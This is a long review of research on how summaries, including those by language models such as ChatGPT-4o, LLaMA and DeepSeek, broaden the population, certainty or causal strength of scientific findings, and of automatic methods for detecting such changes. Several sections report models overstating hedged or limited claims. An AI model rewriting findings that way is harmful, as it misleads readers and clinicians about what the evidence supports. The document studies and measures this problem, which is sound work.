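Researchers have mostly coded scope by looking for grammatical signs of a general claim, such as the present tense or a missing quantifier, because the population itself is hard to check. A coder can see that a summary has dropped "may" by comparing two sentences, but the limit on a population is often stated elsewhere in the paper. For example, a paper may give its participants' ages only in the methods section. A summary could then copy the paper's last sentence, "The drug reduced falls", exactly and still leave readers thinking of adults in general.

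Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, distinguish two ways researchers can widen a population. Researchers who studied 100 smokers in the US may draw a conclusion about all smokers. Or they may describe their sample too loosely, calling a group of American men "smokers" without generalising at all. A coder has to look up who took part to catch the loose description. Peters et al. checked only nationality, leaving out age and gender to keep the work manageable, so they wouldn't have noticed "adults over 65" becoming "adults".

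### What does a generic assert?

Generics add a second difficulty because they don't state a quantity. To decide whether "Older adults benefit from the drug" is a stronger claim than "Most older adults benefit from the drug", a coder needs to know how many older adults the generic covers, and there is no agreed answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that "Books are paperbacks" is false although "Books are usually paperbacks" is true, so holding for most members isn't enough to make a generic true. It isn't necessary either, since "Ducks lay eggs" is true although most ducks don't lay eggs.

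The linguist Ariel Cohen proposed a way round this, which Lemeire, in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, explains and then criticises. In Cohen's theory, "Ks are F" is true if

$$P\big(F \mid K \text{ and } (F \text{ or an alternative to } F)\big) > 0.5$$

For "Birds lay eggs", the alternatives to laying eggs are other ways of producing offspring. Only birds that produce offspring count, and the sentence is true because these birds lay eggs.

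Lemeire objects that scientists often use generics to report averages. The paper "Americans overestimate social class mobility", for example, compared Americans' average estimate with the true figure. It didn't examine how likely any one American was to overestimate.

The same claim can be true on one reading and false on the other. Suppose ten older adults take a drug. Three of them have four fewer falls each than in the year before, and the other seven have one more each. The group has five fewer falls in total, so "Older adults fall less on the drug" is true of the average. But seven of the ten fell more, so the sentence is false on Cohen's theory.

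In Lemeire's own theory, a scientific generic names a property that helps make a category a kind worth studying in a given field, so what a generic implies varies with the discipline. "Sound waves carry gravitational mass" covers every sound wave, while the sentence about Americans doesn't cover every American. Readers and coders need background knowledge to tell the difference.

Readers also seem to infer a higher prevalence from a generic than they require to accept it. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) describes experiments by Cimpian and colleagues about imaginary creatures called lorches. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" when fewer than half of lorches had them, but participants given only the generic guessed that over 90% did. A scientist could therefore write a generic in good faith on modest evidence and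 leave readers with a much stronger impression.

Even finding the generics takes judgement, because English has no unique marker for them, as Crone and Frank note in *Morphosyntactic and Referential Cues to the Identification of Generic Statements*.

### Generic language in psychology papers

Later coders built on *Generic Language in Scientific Communication*, which DeJesus, Callanan, Solis and Gelman published in PNAS in 2019. They searched the titles, abstracts, highlights and significance statements of 1,149 articles from 11 psychology journals for results stated as broad, timeless facts. Callanan described the difference to UC Santa Cruz (2019) as that between "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" and "What 5-year-olds do".

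They found at least one generic in 89% of the articles. This figure makes generics seem more common than they were, because a single sentence was enough for an article to count. According to DeJesus (2020), in *How scientists communicate*, an average of 16% of the codable sentences in abstracts and 40% in highlights were generic. Studies with more participants were no more likely to use generics, which suggests that authors weren't reserving them for their best-supported findings. Articles that reported participants' racial background used generics less often.

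The team then ran three experiments with 1,578 people to see how readers respond. One generic was "People with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information in the environment." A more limited version said that *some* people with dysphoria *were* less sensitive, *under certain circumstances*. Readers judged findings more important when the wording was generic. Clelland and Haigh add that readers found generics more generalisable and more conclusive, but only in some comparisons.

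Clelland and Haigh tested tense and quantifiers separately, using 18 real headlines about health research. Their 101 participants saw each headline as a generic ("Exercise helps teens quit smoking"), in the past tense ("helped teens") or with a quantifier ("helps some teens"). They rated its importance, estimated how many people had taken part in the research and guessed what percentage of the group would benefit. On average, they rated the generics as slightly more important and more generalisable than the versions with "some". They made no such distinction between the generics and the past-tense versions, so they apparently didn't take "helped" to mean that the result came from one particular group.

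### Scope in medical journals

For their 2024 review, Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee adapted these rules to 533 clinical studies from four leading medical journals. They read whole articles and classified every claim about a study's results as restricted or generalised. Restricted claims kept to the study population, used the past tense or included a quantifier such as "some". Generalised claims used the present tense about most people, an unquantified group or nobody in particular, or recommended a treatment for everyone with a condition. An article counted as generalised if it contained at least one generalised claim.

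By this rule, 285 articles (53.5%) were generalised, and only five of those mentioned the sample's country or region in their generalised claims. The rate ranged from 19.1% in *JAMA* to 83.7% in the *Lancet*. House style may explain part of that gap, because the American Medical Association, which publishes *JAMA*, tells authors to limit their conclusions to the population the sample represents.

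The coders counted some hedged claims as generalised, such as "Gene therapy for hemophilia A may enable…". They therefore kept scope separate from commitment, which the causal scales don't do. A claim could still count as generalised if it described the participants precisely. One such claim was that a vaccine "is safe, well-tolerated, and highly effective" in children aged 2–71 months, which left out only the country.

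The review compared researchers' claims with the people they had studied, not with a source text, so it measured the researchers' own overgeneralisation. In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that scientists overgeneralise automatically and often without meaning to.

### Ten models, 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee used similar coding to test language models, this time with the source text as the baseline. They took 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals, and 100 full medical articles. Ten models produced 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and a few of the models produced another 600 of the articles. Two coders searched the conclusions of every source and summary for these markers:

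- a generic, such as "The drug reduces falls"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation, such as "Doctors should prescribe the drug"

Any one of these was enough for a text to be coded as "generalised". A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from, and agreement was high (κ between 0.79 and 0.95, depending on the variable).

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table shows how many generalised summaries each model produced from those 100 abstracts. The second prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means no test was run.

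| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The 26–73% rate for ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek comes from subtracting the original 20 from these numbers. It is a net figure, so summaries that narrowed a claim cancel out some that broadened one. With the simple request, for instance, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed 3, which gives 45. The Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't differ significantly from the abstracts, so the generic claim "language models overgeneralise" hides a lot of variation between models.

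Asking models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11 to 3.26), except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they didn't test this. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

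For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The models' odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the difference in how often the models generalised is smaller than 4.85 suggests. If 20% of the experts' summaries were generalised (odds of 0.25), for example, about 55% of the models' would be (odds of 1.21), which is not quite three times as many. The comparison covered only GPT-4 models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

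All ten models are now outdated. The finding that newer models did worse is outdated too, since it compared models available in early 2024 with those of March 2025. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the study, Grawitch tried the same three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the generalisations didn't reliably appear. Grawitch calls this check anecdotal, and it used a single article. Zyskind's results from late 2026 suggest that the best models still overstate claims, but they concern how models describe related papers, so they don't update the figures in the table.

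### Whose reading should count?

Coders who use grammatical markers assume that readers interpret sentences with those markers more broadly. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each rated 18 findings from psychology and medicine, some worded as generics, some in the past tense and some with "might" or "the study suggests that". They rated scope on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

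Overall, generics did seem broader, by 0.36 points compared with the past tense and 0.30 compared with hedged wording. But the groups read the same generics differently:

| Group | Rating of generics, compared with laypeople |
|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 |

Biomedical researchers' ratings differed from DeepSeek's by about one point on a five-point scale. Switching from a generic to the past tense lowered the researchers' ratings more than laypeople's, and it lowered the models' ratings less, if at all.

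Whether changing "reduced falls" to "reduces falls" counts as widening the claim could therefore depend on which readers judge it. Medical researchers would probably see a clear change, and patients a smaller one. An LLM judge that reads both versions as applying to nearly everyone would have little reason to flag the change. Researchers are the better guide to what a paper's authors meant, and laypeople to what the public will conclude, so neither group can be the standard for every summary.

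Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings also mix how broad a sentence sounds with what the rater knows about the evidence. "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" may get a high score because it sounds broad, or because the rater knows that the finding has held up in many populations. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing other research, but a faithfulness check has to exclude that research.

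When asked how best to report a significant result of medium size, 64% of the people chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek favoured the same wording as the people. That wording is awkward to code. The 2024 review grouped "the study suggests that" with unhedged generics, whereas the 2026 study treated it as a hedge.

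### When is a broader summary a mistake?

Grawitch argues that a summary in the present tense may be ordinary shorthand. Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the abstract, one of the most cautious parts of a paper, and scored every step beyond its wording as an error. Scientists generalise more freely in their discussion sections, and readers expect some interpretation in a summary, so what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. In Grawitch's view, the study measures how closely models keep to a text but can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

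Some of the study's own examples support this. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of certain cancers. DeepSeek's summary said "is associated with" and kept the population, but the study counted it as an overgeneralisation because the claim had become a generic. That change seems unlikely to mislead anyone. In another example, an abstract said that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had diabetes during pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this example as a change of tense, although the change from association to causation matters far more.

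A critic who thinks tense is unimportant can't use the researchers' totals to set the harmless cases aside. For the four older models, the researchers break the results down by marker. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. The definitions make this likely, since a generic is in the present tense by definition and a recommendation nearly always is.

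Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics can be justified and can make science easier to follow, and they didn't assess whether the broader claims were warranted. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original. They also have evidence that summaries can be short without broadening claims, because the human-written summaries in *Journal Watch* didn't differ significantly from the articles in their rate of generalised conclusions. Grawitch regards those summaries as an unusually restrained genre, and Peters and Chin-Yee agree that a university press office might do worse.

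The reply is mostly right for a faithfulness check, because its user wants to know what the source supports. Someone who asks what a trial means for her own treatment is asking for an inference, which needs a different check. Tense is still a weak marker, because leading medical journals often prefer the past tense as a matter of style. A summary that drops it may not be dropping any caution that the authors intended.

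### Marking each text or comparing two

Peters and Chin-Yee coded each text separately and then compared the codes. Wührl and colleagues instead showed people two findings and asked which was more general. Coders agree far better on markers (κ of at least 0.79, against 0.20), presumably because a verb's tense is there on the page. But the markers can stay the same while the population changes, as these invented pairs show:

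| Source | Summary | Markers | Which is more general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced falls in adults over 65. | The drug reduced falls in adults. | No change | Summary |
| The drug reduced falls in adults over 65. | The drug reduces falls in adults over 65. | Broader | Debatable |
| The drug reduced falls in adults over 65. | The drug reduced falls in women. | No change | Neither |
| The drug reduced bone loss in mice. | The drug reduced bone loss in older adults. | No change | Neither |

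Marker coding also can't detect further widening of a claim that is already generalised. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were already generalised, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals. A summary of one of those 88 couldn't add to the count of overgeneralisations, however far it widened the claim. The example sentence "In adults over 65, daily use of the drug may be associated with fewer falls" is in the present tense with no quantifier, so it would probably count as already generalised, and none of its three strengthened versions would register as a change.

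Comparing two findings avoids the ceiling and should catch "adults over 65" becoming "adults". But it fails when neither sentence states the limit on the population. If a paper's conclusion is "The drug reduced falls" and the participants' ages appear only in the methods section, a summary that repeats the conclusion will look equally general, and one that adds "in adults" may look narrower.

Both methods struggle when a summary replaces one population with another. Mice and older adults don't overlap, so an annotator comparing a claim about mice with one about older adults could correctly answer that neither is broader. If the summary leaves out the mice and says only "The drug reduced bone loss", a comparison should show that the claim is now more general, but the markers still won't change.

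Sumner and colleagues, and later Bratton and colleagues, coded whether texts about animal research applied the results to people. The same approach would work for age, sex or country if someone first looked up who took part in the study.

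## How well can changes in claim strength be measured automatically?

A language model can detect many changes in certainty if it sees both versions of a claim and has to pick the one that sounds more certain. Researchers have tested recent models less on whether they can detect when a correlation is restated as a cause, and no published method seems to separately measure whether a claim has been extended to a broader population.

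There are three main ways to measure a change automatically. Suppose a source says "The drug may reduce falls" and a summary says "The drug reduces falls":

- Score and subtract: a model grades each sentence separately, and the difference between the grades shows how far the claim has moved.
- Classify the pair: a model reads both sentences and labels the summary weaker, the same or stronger.
- Compare blind: a model reads both sentences without knowing which is the source, and picks the stronger one.

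### Exaggeration in press releases

Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, compared scoring with pair classification. They built 663 sentence pairs using the causal grades that coders had given papers and press releases in the two studies by Sumner, Bratton and their colleagues. Each pair has the main conclusion of an abstract and the matching sentence from the press release. The press release's claim was stronger in 144 pairs, weaker in 113 and equally strong in 406.

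That is little data for training a model, so they turned the task into filling in a blank, which language models of the time already did well. For a pair, the model completed the text "Scientists claim A. Reporters claim B. The reporters' claims are ___." A word such as "mistaken" meant that the reporters' claims were stronger, "explicit" that they were equally strong and "preliminary" that they were weaker. To rate the strength of the claim in a single sentence, the model filled in "estimated" for a correlation, "cautious" for a conditional cause and "proven" for a direct cause. Their best method trained the model on both tasks together.

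They measured success by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the model finds. A program that always answered "same" would have a macro F1 of about 0.25.

| Method | Labelled training data | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the pair | 100 pairs, 200 single sentences | 0.47 |
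| Score and compare | 100 pairs, 200 single sentences | 0.57 |
| Score and compare | 100 pairs, 4,500 single sentences | 0.61 |

Scoring did better with the same amount of data, but the test favoured it because the correct labels also came from comparing two grades, and a wrong grade often still led to the correct label. For example, if the abstract reports a correlation and the press release a direct cause, a model that grades the press release as a conditional cause still gets the answer "stronger".

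The models were worst at telling conditional causal claims ("may reduce") from direct ones ("reduces"). They did much better on exaggerations that started from a correlation.

### Separate classifiers for cause, certainty and generality

Wührl and colleagues trained a classifier for each type of label in their 800 pairs. The causality and certainty classifiers take one finding at a time as input, so detecting a change requires comparing their results for the two findings in a pair. The generality classifier takes both findings as input.

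The scores in their 2024 preprint are inconsistent. The introduction gives best macro F1 scores of 0.58 for causality, 0.56 for certainty and 0.57 for generality, but the results section gives averages over five runs of 0.54, 0.53 and 0.47 for SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers. Belem and colleagues, who cite the published version, also give 0.53 for certainty, so the lower figures are safer to use. Each task had three labels, so random guessing would score around 0.33.

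Wührl and colleagues also gave three general language models (LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral) the instructions that the human annotators had used. None scored above 0.46 for causality, 0.30 for certainty or 0.33 for generality. These models are long outdated, so the scores don't indicate how well prompting would work now.

They then ran the causality and certainty classifiers on about 107,000 automatically matched pairs. The classifiers rated the vast majority of findings in tweets as more certain than the paper, whereas people gave that rating to only 33% of tweets in the 800 pairs they labelled. The two samples differ, so both figures could be right, but a classifier biased towards labelling tweets "certain" would produce the same gap. A hand check of 108 findings showed that about a quarter of the "certain" labels were wrong.

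### Scores that are already near the top

Belem and colleagues tested older certainty classifiers on sentences whose certainty they had altered. They took 400 scientific findings and had two language models edit a few words of each to produce versions that sounded less certain, more certain and about as certain as the original. Three of the researchers labelled 150 of the pairs. They agreed well on those with weakened or strengthened certainty (κ of about 0.74) but poorly on those with unchanged certainty (0.22).

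A certainty classifier gives the probability that a sentence is certain and the probability that it is uncertain. Belem and colleagues turned these into one score and subtracted:

$$C(x) = P(\text{certain}\mid x) - P(\text{uncertain}\mid x), \qquad \Delta = C(\text{edited}) - C(\text{original})$$

The change $\Delta$ can run from −2 to 2. These are the median changes:

| Classifier | Weakened sentences | Strengthened sentences |
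|---|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens, framing | −0.75 | about 0 |
| Pei and Jurgens, probability | −1.93 | about 0 |
| Wührl and colleagues, retrained | −1.03 | 0.04 |

The classifiers' scores changed clearly for the weakened sentences but hardly at all for the strengthened ones, because many of the originals already scored close to the maximum. In one example, an edit changed "suggested" to "strongly support", and the probability of "certain" rose only from 0.997 to 0.999.

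Such classifiers can still detect some dropped hedges. If adding "may" to a sentence lowers its score, removing that "may" must raise the score by the same amount. But they miss the loss of hedges that they don't treat as uncertain, such as "suggested". A radiology report described a heart that "appears top normal in size", and a model's rewrite called its size normal. The retrained classifier put both versions in the same class.

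Asking a language model for a score has the same problem. When GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, rated each sentence from 0 to 1, the median change was about 0 for both weakened and strengthened sentences. Belem and colleagues think this happened because the prompt didn't show the model what a more certain version would look like.

### Which version sounds surer?

Showing the model both versions worked much better. Belem and colleagues asked two models which text in a pair expressed more certainty, or whether they tied. The models saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The table shows how many pairs out of 100 they judged correctly in both orders:

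| Judge | Weakened | Strengthened | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52 | 69 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88 | 80 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning first | 99 | 91 | 62 |

Chen and colleagues' judges, which graded sentences instead of comparing them, changed their verdicts for only 21% of removed hedges. The tests used different models and edits, but the gap suggests that a judge needs both the original wording and a direct question about certainty.

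The extra sensitivity came with lower invariance. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini found a change in 13 of the 100 unchanged pairs, nine upward and four downward. It gave inconsistent answers on another 25. In its written reasoning, it often described a difference as minimal but still judged one wording stronger, as with "may serve" and "could function as".

For the main experiments, Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini with five possible answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They again ran each pair in both orders and combined the answers cautiously:

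| Verdict on the summary, source shown first | Verdict on the summary, source shown second | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly surer | Clearly surer | Clearly surer |
| Clearly surer | Slightly surer | Slightly surer |
| Slightly surer | Slightly less sure | Tie |

Reversing the order of the texts matters because judges can favour a text for its position. On the scientific sentences, between 7% and 18% of pairs got different answers in the two orders, depending on the task and the model that wrote the text. When a stronger model, GPT-5.1, reviewed these conflicts, it rated half of them as ties. Another third stayed unresolved because GPT-5.1's answer also changed with the order.

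### Checking the judge against 129 people

Belem and colleagues then compared the judge with people on 240 pairs of original and rewritten findings. They recruited 138 annotators, excluded nine for reasons such as failing an attention check, and had each person rate 20 pairs on the same five-point scale.

The annotators agreed weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25. That is close to the agreement in Wührl and colleagues' certainty task, even though these annotators saw both versions side by side. To qualify, they had to choose the majority answer on at least four of five practice pairs, so the screening may have excluded people with more unusual readings.

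When individuals disagree this much, their average is a better standard than any one of them. Belem and colleagues measured how closely the judge's ratings followed that average, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The judge scored 0.47, while individual annotators, each compared with the average of the others, scored 0.34 on average. The retrained classifier scored 0.16 lower than the judge (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.25), close to the average for a single annotator.

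The judge is therefore a reasonable replacement for one more annotator, but annotators disagree so often that this is an easy standard to meet. With a correlation of 0.47, many of its verdicts on individual pairs could be wrong. It is better suited to comparing models over hundreds of sentences, where errors can partly cancel out, than to deciding whether one summary is faithful.

### How rewriting changes certainty

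Belem and colleagues used the judge to test five language models. The models paraphrased 397 scientific findings or rewrote them as if for the *New York Times*. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports or simplified them for patients. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of rewrites that changed the level of certainty. The last two show the number of increases per decrease.

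| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

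Most of these changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the "clearly" verdicts, the rate for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Some of the slight changes may be false alarms, since the judge found differences in 13% of the unchanged pairs in the earlier test. That test used a different prompt, so its error rate may not apply here, but the lowest rates in the table are no higher than 13%.

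News writing has its own conventions, which may explain part of the rise from paraphrase to news. The same judge found a change in 23.9% of real news sentences about these findings, well below the rate for any of the models. The journalists worked from more than one sentence and under different instructions, so the comparison isn't controlled.

Shortening explains only part of the increase in certainty. Even when rewrites were within one word of the source's length, several models made about 45–55% of news sentences more certain. A check that looks only for deleted hedges would miss many of these changes, because a model can replace a cautious verb with a firm one. For example, Claude Haiku turned a factor that "appears to" matter into one that heavily influences a decision.

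### Larger models and repeated paraphrase

In news rewriting, larger models in some families changed certainty less often. The rate fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% with Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed certainty in 69.5% of cases, slightly less often than Flash-Lite. The full GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1% of cases, slightly more often than nano, but raised it in only 15.1% and lowered it about twice as often. Not all language models, then, tend to inflate certainty. On X-ray paraphrases, size made no consistent difference.

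GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate of the GPT models on both tasks, which is suspicious because it was also the judge. Belem and colleagues repeated the comparison with the retrained classifier, and the GPT models ranked in the same order, so self-preference probably doesn't explain its low rate.

When models paraphrased text repeatedly, nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but increases in certainty kept accumulating in X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while decreases stayed roughly flat. In one chain, fluid that "could be" present became fluid that "may be" present, then fluid that was present. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedging words as the scientific ones, which gave the models more hedges to weaken, but Belem and colleagues don't treat this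 as a proven cause.

Setting the temperature to 0 raised the rate of change in scientific text by 9–20%, mostly through increases in certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee had found that the same setting made overgeneralisation less likely. The studies used different models and measured different changes, so a setting that reduces overgeneralisation may not keep hedges intact.

### Asking the model to preserve certainty

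Belem and colleagues added three instructions one at a time: preserve the meaning, don't hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average rate of change fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

Unlike the other two instructions, the one about certainty also brought increases and decreases roughly into balance. But about 40% of the rewrites still changed the level of certainty. Because increases and decreases cancel out, the average signed change could be close to zero, and a metric that reports only that average could make the prompt look like a complete fix.

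An extended version of the judge handles whole documents by matching the claims in two texts before comparing them. Across paraphrases and summaries of 500 abstracts, 15–25% of matched claims changed in strength, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These results are provisional because nobody has checked this version of the judge against independent human ratings, and a wrong match would make the comparison meaningless.

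### Why similarity scores don't help

A similarity score looks like a simpler way to find changes, but it measures the wrong thing. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity compares the two lists $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, which usually indicates that the texts are about the same thing. When Belem and colleagues compared the original findings with the edited versions, the median similarity was close to 1 for both the weakened and the strengthened sentences. They used the score to confirm that the edits had kept the subject matter, but the result also shows that a strengthened claim can score as nearly identical to its source.

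They used a single small embedding model, and another might separate the versions better. But no embedding model would make the score show which version makes the stronger claim, because swapping $u$ and $v$ leaves the score unchanged. Comparing "may reduce" with "reduces" gives the same score as the reverse. This difference in wording can change what a system does with a claim. Kwon (2026) found in *Manufactured Confidence* that AI agents acted on flatly worded records far more often than on hedged ones.

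### Scoring a claim against the paper's own evidence

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far a paper's claims go beyond the evidence in the same paper. The system takes a claim from the abstract or introduction, finds the relevant passages, tables and figures in the body, and scores the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated).

The training data consisted of 10,641 claims from 872 machine learning papers with public peer reviews. Eight language models scored each claim, once from the paper alone and again with each review as extra context. Adding a review raised the score by only 0.028 on average. For testing, the correct answer was the average of all these scores.

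The best system was a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B that was given the figures as input. Its scores correlated at 0.65 with the averages. On a stricter measure that also penalises scores for being too high or too low overall, it reached 0.58, compared with 0.32 before fine-tuning and 0.49 for the best models that weren't fine-tuned.

These figures mainly show that one model can learn to predict the average score given by eight others. The evidence that the scores match human judgement is limited, because only two people checked the labels, on 30 claims. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62).

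A case study gives a better idea of how the score responds to wording. James and colleagues took a claim from a paper on how sentence embeddings change during training, wrote several versions of it, and kept the evidence fixed:

| Wording of the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Observations suggest that movement towards the origin is one of several dynamics | 0.10 |
| The embedding space moves towards the origin during training | 0.20 |
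| Analyses indicate a consistent inward movement that clarifies under-represented regions | 0.60 |
| A formal proof shows that embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The scores rise as expected, but the versions differ in several ways at once. The claim that scored 0.60 adds both the word "consistent" and an effect the experiments didn't measure, so we can't tell from its score how much each addition contributed.

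RIGOURATE is also unsuitable as a faithfulness metric on its own because it uses the paper's evidence as the baseline. It would penalise a summary that faithfully copied an overstated abstract. If the abstract was more cautious than the results required, a summary could drop its hedges and still score well.

### Which changes does each method cover?

| Method | Dropped hedge | Widened population | Causal upgrade |
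|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and Augenstein | Only in causal claims | No | Yes |
| Wührl and colleagues: causality | No | No | From association to cause |
| Wührl and colleagues: certainty | Yes | No | Only if the claim sounds surer |
| Wührl and colleagues: generality | No | Partly | No |
| Belem and colleagues | Yes | No | Only if the claim sounds surer |
| RIGOURATE | Mixed into one score | Mixed into one score | Mixed into one score |

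Some of Belem and colleagues' examples turn a correlation into a causal claim. One source said that a property of a cell channel "is correlated with" its activation, and Gemini's news version said that the property "directly dictates" how the channel opens and closes. But the judge compares only how confident the texts sound, so it can miss a change from "is associated with" to "reduces". Pei and Jurgens's ratings can miss this change too.

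Automatic measures still cover changes in population the least. The generality classifier is the closest to a direct measure, but its results were uneven. The best SciBERT version had an F1 of 0.72 when the report was more general than the paper, but 0.49 when the paper was more general. Wührl and colleagues left generality out of their large analysis for this reason. Even a reliable version wouldn't distinguish a broader population from a broader outcome, because its training labels don't make that distinction.

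## What would a metric need in order to track direction and scope?

A metric that tracks direction and scope would compare each summary claim with the matching source claim, one feature at a time, and record whether the feature became stronger, became weaker or stayed the same. Researchers have tested some parts of this design, but no one seems to have built a metric that does it for certainty, causation and population together.

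The closest existing system is the claim tracker in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. A language model lists the claims in a paragraph, reads a rewrite, and labels each claim kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped (limited to the tested settings), retracted or dropped. These labels show direction, but each claim gets only one, and "scoped" takes priority over "strengthened". Suppose a rewrite turned "may be associated with fewer falls" into "reduced falls in the patients tested". Under the tracker's rules this would count as scoped, and the results would not show that the rewrite dropped the hedge and turned an association into a causal claim. A metric therefore needs a separate result for each feature, such as hedging, causation and scope.

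### Finding the source claim and its limits

A metric should first match claims about the same treatment and outcome, because only those can be meaningfully compared. It should then check that the effect runs in the same direction in both. "The drug increases falls" contradicts "The drug reduces falls", so neither is a stronger version of the other.

Existing scores can miss even a reversed effect. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a drug study that found a decrease and a machine-written report that called it an increase. FActScore, a metric that splits text into claims, gave the report a perfect 1.00 because the report reused the study's numbers. For another trial, FActScore gave 0.00 to a correct report of a rise from 2.77 to 5.76.

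The metric also has to gather the claim's qualifiers from the whole source, since a paper may give its participants' ages only in the methods section. James and colleagues tested a related task, finding the passages in a paper that bear on a claim. They measured the share of relevant passages that appeared in a model's top 20 results, and the best model after training reached 48%. Its first results were usually relevant, and many claims probably had more than 20 relevant passages. But a missed passage could still contain the only mention that participants were over 65.

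Searching for standard details works better. *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025) extracts the fields of a trial registry from published papers. On about 100 trials, its Gemini and GPT models scored 0.99 for minimum age, sex and eligibility criteria, while its Claude model scored 0.77. *ReviewPilot* (2026) extracts data for systematic reviews and used a stricter test, in which each value had to match the reference answer and come with an excerpt that a program could locate in the paper. Its system passed for 70–71% of values, compared with 53–56% for a single prompt. An excerpt that passes this test might still not support the value.

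A population is harder to identify when a paper only implies it. *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (2026) classifies abstracts by population, treatment, comparison, outcome and study design, and expert reviewers identified implicit population definitions as a systematic cause of failure. The people eligible for a trial can also differ from the people a result covers. A trial may enrol all adults but find an effect only in those over 65, so copying the eligibility criteria would give the wrong population for that finding.

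### Five features to record

The metric would record five features of each claim:

| Feature | From weaker to stronger |
|---|---|
| Relation | association → cause |
| Certainty | possible → likely → stated outright |
| Population | a group → a wider group that includes it |
| Conditions | "daily use for a year" → "daily use" → "use" |
| Attribution | "the authors argue that…" → stated as fact |

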